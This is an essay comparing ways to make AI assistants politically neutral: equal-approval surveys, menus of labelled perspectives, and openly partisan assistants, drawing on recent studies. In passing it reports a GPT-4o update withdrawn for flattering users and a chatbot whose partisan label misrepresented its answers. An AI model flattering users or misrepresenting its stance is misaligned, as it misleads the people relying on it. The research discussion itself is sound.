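By this list, an assistant is approximately neutral if it gives liberals and conservatives the same answer on abortion, but also if it does the opposite and agrees with each of them. The second approach, called "reflective neutrality", is just accommodation, and Fisher and colleagues themselves mark it as failing on fairness. If neutrality comes in degrees, we need a way to measure how close an answer gets to it.

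### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, based a measure of neutrality on Wikipedia's neutrality policy in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under that policy, the test is whether the main parties to a dispute could read an article and agree that it presents their views accurately, even if they disagree with each other. Stray proposed surveying people on each side of an issue and choosing the answer that the most people on both sides would accept.

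Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made this precise. For a question x, each possible answer y gets an approval score between 0 and 1 from each side, written s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y). An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

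y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Here "argmin" means the answer that makes the gap as small as possible. Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval.

Suppose a user asks whether to raise the minimum wage, and researchers test three answers (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Supporters of a rise | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a rise | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
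| Gives the best case for each side | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Calls the issue complicated and stops | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The evasive answer has no gap in approval between the two sides, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer the answer that gives each side's case. The one-sided answer is on the frontier, because supporters like no other answer as much, but its gap is large. The answer that gives both cases therefore does best. Without the frontier requirement, answers that everybody dislikes equally would do well on the test.

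The result depends on which answers the researchers try. If nobody had written the answer that presents both cases, the evasive answer would have been on the frontier and won.

Equality can also lower average approval. If one answer scores 0.70 with supporters and 0.60 with opponents, and another scores 0.61 with both, the rule picks the second, although approval falls nine points among supporters and rises only one among opponents. Stray and colleagues defend equality with John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing which side they will be on. Someone who mainly wants as many people as possible to trust the assistant might prefer the less equal answer.

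### Testing the definition on 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that mostly divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged on either side. Five models answered each question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote three answers to each question, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs. This made 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

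The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and then rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, called PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. These are the average approval scores across all 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
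|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers did best. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 percent on average, and they won on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other kind of answer won more than three. The default answers of GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude all pleased liberals more than conservatives on average, although an earlier Gemini model had seemed almost neutral in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant. On a few issues, including school vouchers, most of the default answers pleased conservatives more.

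Grok's default leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation, so it looks almost perfectly even overall. It was on the frontier for only one issue. On most issues, some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less, as was true of the evasive answer in the example.

Participants answered on a five-point scale, where 0.5 stands for "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 for "agree". A score of 0.68 therefore means that the typical reaction to a balanced answer was mild approval, not that 68 percent of people approved.

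People approved of answers on their own side more than balanced ones, but the difference was small, averaging less than 10 percent. It was much larger on a few issues, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

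When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the average drop was no more than 2 percent. So people can recognise that an answer is fair while wishing it had agreed with them. Fairness ratings seem a better basis for the test than general approval, and they are also closer to Stray's original proposal, which was to ask readers whether the answer fairly included their view.

It is encouraging that such a simple method worked. GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers from a fixed template with its reasoning turned off, which a developer could copy cheaply. But Stray and colleagues didn't systematically test middle positions such as "a modest rise, phased in slowly." That is a stance, and it might please both sides as much as a balanced answer does. The study shows that balance does better than one-sided advocacy, but it doesn't show that an assistant should never take a stance.

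Participants also rated answers to other people's questions, one at a time. Their preferences may differ when they can choose the assistant themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot, when they want a fact checked. If further research confirms this, some people may prefer an assistant they expect to share their politics to a neutral one.

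### Approval is not truth

An answer could win approval from both sides by leaving out a fact that one side dislikes. Suppose opponents of a carbon tax believe it would make poor households worse off, as Joan did. An answer that mentions the $800 payments might lose some of their approval, and one that leaves out the payments might score more evenly, in which case the test would favour the less informative answer.

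Stray and colleagues limited the study to disputes over values partly for this reason. When facts come up in such disputes, they expect each side to mark down the other's misleading arguments, which would push the winning answer towards accuracy. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their rule makes answers more accurate.

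Both sides might approve of a misleading argument, because people don't reliably catch an assistant's mistakes. In two experiments by He and colleagues, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines before and after checking them with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. The chatbots usually moved trust in the right direction, but they also changed people's minds when their answers were wrong or inconclusive.

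A developer could reduce the problem by checking accuracy first and comparing approval only among the accurate answers. In the formula, this means removing inaccurate answers before working out the frontier. Somebody still has to check the answers, but they can check a claim about household payments against evidence, which they can't do with a judgment about fairness.

### Choosing the sides

The test also needs someone to decide what the sides are. On the minimum wage, Stray and colleagues divided participants into those who supported a federal minimum of $15 and those who opposed it. This puts someone who thinks $12 is the right figure on the same side as someone who wants to abolish the minimum wage. An answer could satisfy this group on average without including either view.

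Defining sides separately for each issue is still better than dividing everyone into liberals and conservatives, because a test based only on party would miss disagreements that don't follow party lines. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and views on the death penalty and labour unions fitted the left-right division poorly.

Stray and colleagues suggest using survey data to identify the sides in future versions. One method divides a population of n people into k groups and guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. But Stray thought three to five groups might be the practical limit for researchers. With five groups, the guarantee covers only views held by at least a fifth of the population. Covering a view held by 3 percent would take 34 groups, which is too many sides for a readable answer.

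They reply that equal approval helps minorities, because a side with 10 percent of the population counts as much as one with 90 percent. This is true of a minority that qualifies as a side, but one that falls just short may not benefit at all. A small group within a side also has little influence. If 5 percent of the people on one side went from approving of an answer to strongly disapproving of it, their side's average would fall by less than 0.04.

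Counting people also differs from Hand's criterion, which is whether a view is consistent with reason. Stray and colleagues would generally include a view that enough people hold, even if it is wrong or repugnant, with exceptions such as incitement to imminent violence. They argue that people who are shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. That worry is reasonable, but the test can create false balance whenever a bad argument becomes popular. It would be safer to use approval to decide how an assistant presents open questions, and something like Hand's criterion to decide which questions are open.

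All the participants were Americans on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay. They were mostly women and tended to be young, and the researchers had to raise the pay to recruit enough conservatives. Those conservatives may be unusually comfortable with technology. The method should work in other countries, since it doesn't assume American parties, but an answer that both sides approve of in the United States may not satisfy both sides in Turkey.

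Even a perfect result would mainly address the argument from trust. Stray and colleagues say that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, and participants who approved of an answer tended to say they could trust the AI that wrote it. High approval ratings won't reassure someone who thinks a company has no right to so much influence.

### A menu of labelled perspectives

Andrew Hall proposes a different approach in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. He imagines a user who asks ChatGPT whether the government should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, reads the summary of both sides, and then asks what they personally should think. Hall would rather the assistant offer a menu of perspectives, such as an LGBTQ+ rights one and a socially conservative one, than guess the user's politics and quietly tailor its answer. The user could then ask for a perspective and know which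 one they were getting.

Hall's main argument is that guessing what users want is unreliable. Someone who asks a political question may be undecided, angry or just testing the assistant, and a model that guesses will drift towards agreeing with them. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model far too agreeable. A menu avoids this problem because users say what they want. It also fits the US government's exception for political judgments that users request or can easily see.

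Hall built a rough version as a web app, which first gives a neutral answer and then lets the user pick a perspective. He describes three ways a chatbot could do something similar:

- It could answer normally and then invite the user to see a particular perspective. This is the least intrusive design, but people may rarely accept the invitation.
- It could show answers from different perspectives side by side. Users would be sure to see more than one, but might find this tiresome.
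- It could ask users to choose a perspective before they start. This makes the choice explicit, but most conversations aren't about politics, and users might forget what they had chosen.

Someone also has to write the perspectives. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta, recognises that a company could easily produce a caricature. He suggests that political groups could help write their own, that outsiders could offer theirs in a marketplace, or that companies could base them on politicians' published speeches. Choosing which perspectives to include raises the same problem as choosing the sides. One reader of Hall's post wondered why the app offered MAGA and libertarian perspectives but not Green or social democratic ones.

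On the minimum wage, the restaurant trade association and the union could each write a perspective, and a user could read both. Labeling the perspectives makes this more honest than accommodation, but does little to reduce their influence. In the budget experiment with GPT-3.5, people who noticed that the model was biased were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Offering several perspectives still lets users choose who tries to persuade them, which is valuable even if the persuasion works just as well.

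### Openly partisan assistants

Companies could also build assistants that always take one side and advertise that they do. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* points out that Europeans already read highly partisan newspapers that tell them how to vote, and asks why chatbots should have to be more neutral. In the United States, neutral news is fairly recent. According to *AI’s Political Architecture*, almost 90 percent of urban daily newspapers that covered politics in 1870 advertised a party connection.

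This is what Fisher and colleagues mean by neutrality across all systems together. No single assistant has to be neutral if there are enough assistants with different views and users know which views each one has. So far, neither condition is met, because most leading models lean left and the assistants advertised as having another position don't always have it.

When Brookings gave chatbots two political quizzes in 2025, Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, came out as the most conservative one tested. But it changed its answer to 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers repeated them. The Washington Post later asked six models open questions. Half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and it gave such answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

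Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or Arya may pick conservative options in a quiz but write like other models when asked to explain a position. Either way, a conservative who relied on the label would often have received liberal arguments, so an openly partisan assistant needs independent testing as much as a neutral one does.

Partisan assistants might also move further apart without anyone planning it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible spiral in which people choose models that suit their politics, the models learn from those users' feedback, and the resulting differences attract even more partisan audiences.

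There is evidence for the start of the spiral. Törnberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when paid for accuracy. To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg's team trained two copies of each model on simulated preferences, one from a 90 percent Democratic audience and the other from a 90 percent Republican one. The two copies then gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model.

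Real audiences are much less divided than that. With gentler training, two of the models diverged on less than 4 percent of the questions. The full spiral has appeared only in a simulation. A developer can also prevent it by pooling feedback from all kinds of users. In a small test, pooling reduced the share of questions on which copies differed from 32 percent to 4 percent. A company that sells its assistant to one party has less reason to do this.

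Research on newspapers suggests that an AI assistant's audience would affect its slant more than its owner would. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a well-known study which found that a newspaper's slant follows its readers' preferences and that ownership explains little of it. Grok may be an exception, since Musk could have its instructions changed overnight, whereas a newspaper owner has to work through a newsroom.

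### Honesty, exposure and power

All three approaches can be honest, but in different ways. A balanced answer presents the debate honestly but doesn't reveal the model's own lean, so a developer needs to disclose that separately. A labelled perspective makes clear to users that they are reading advocacy, but unless a real group wrote it, it may not match a view that anyone holds. A partisan assistant can be the most candid of the three if its label is accurate, but Arya's label often wasn't.

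Balanced answers are best at exposing people to other views, because users see the opposing case without having to look for it. Hall's side-by-side design does this too, but his other designs rely on users being curious enough to look. A market of partisan assistants does worst, since users have to consult a second assistant to hear the other side. In the experiment Törnberg and colleagues cite, 71 percent of participants went back to a model they had preferred before. A partisan assistant can still correct its users on facts. The chatbots He and colleagues tested reduced trust in false headlines whichever side the chatbot leaned towards.

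In theory, a market of partisan assistants looks best when judged by how far it concentrates influence. If dozens of companies offered assistants with different politics, no single one could move a national vote very far. But Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, 8 percent used Grok and 6 percent used Claude. If those companies all adopted a political line now, the result would be much closer to having one dominant newspaper than many competing ones. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, alongside competition, users should have a say in how companies design and train their models.

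Balanced answers leave most of the power with the developer, which still picks the arguments that everyone reads. The approval test would give some of that power to the public if outsiders ran the surveys and published the results. With a menu, the developer still decides what to offer and in what order, although a marketplace open to any group would weaken its control.

These approaches can work together. Hall's app starts with a neutral answer, and Stray and colleagues want several widely trusted AIs to be neutral, but not every AI. Combining the approaches would also help a user who already knows the usual considerations about the minimum wage and asks what the assistant itself thinks. Another balanced answer would tell them nothing new, but the assistant could offer the best case a union would make and the best case a restaurant owner would make, label each one, and let the user choose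 which to read first.
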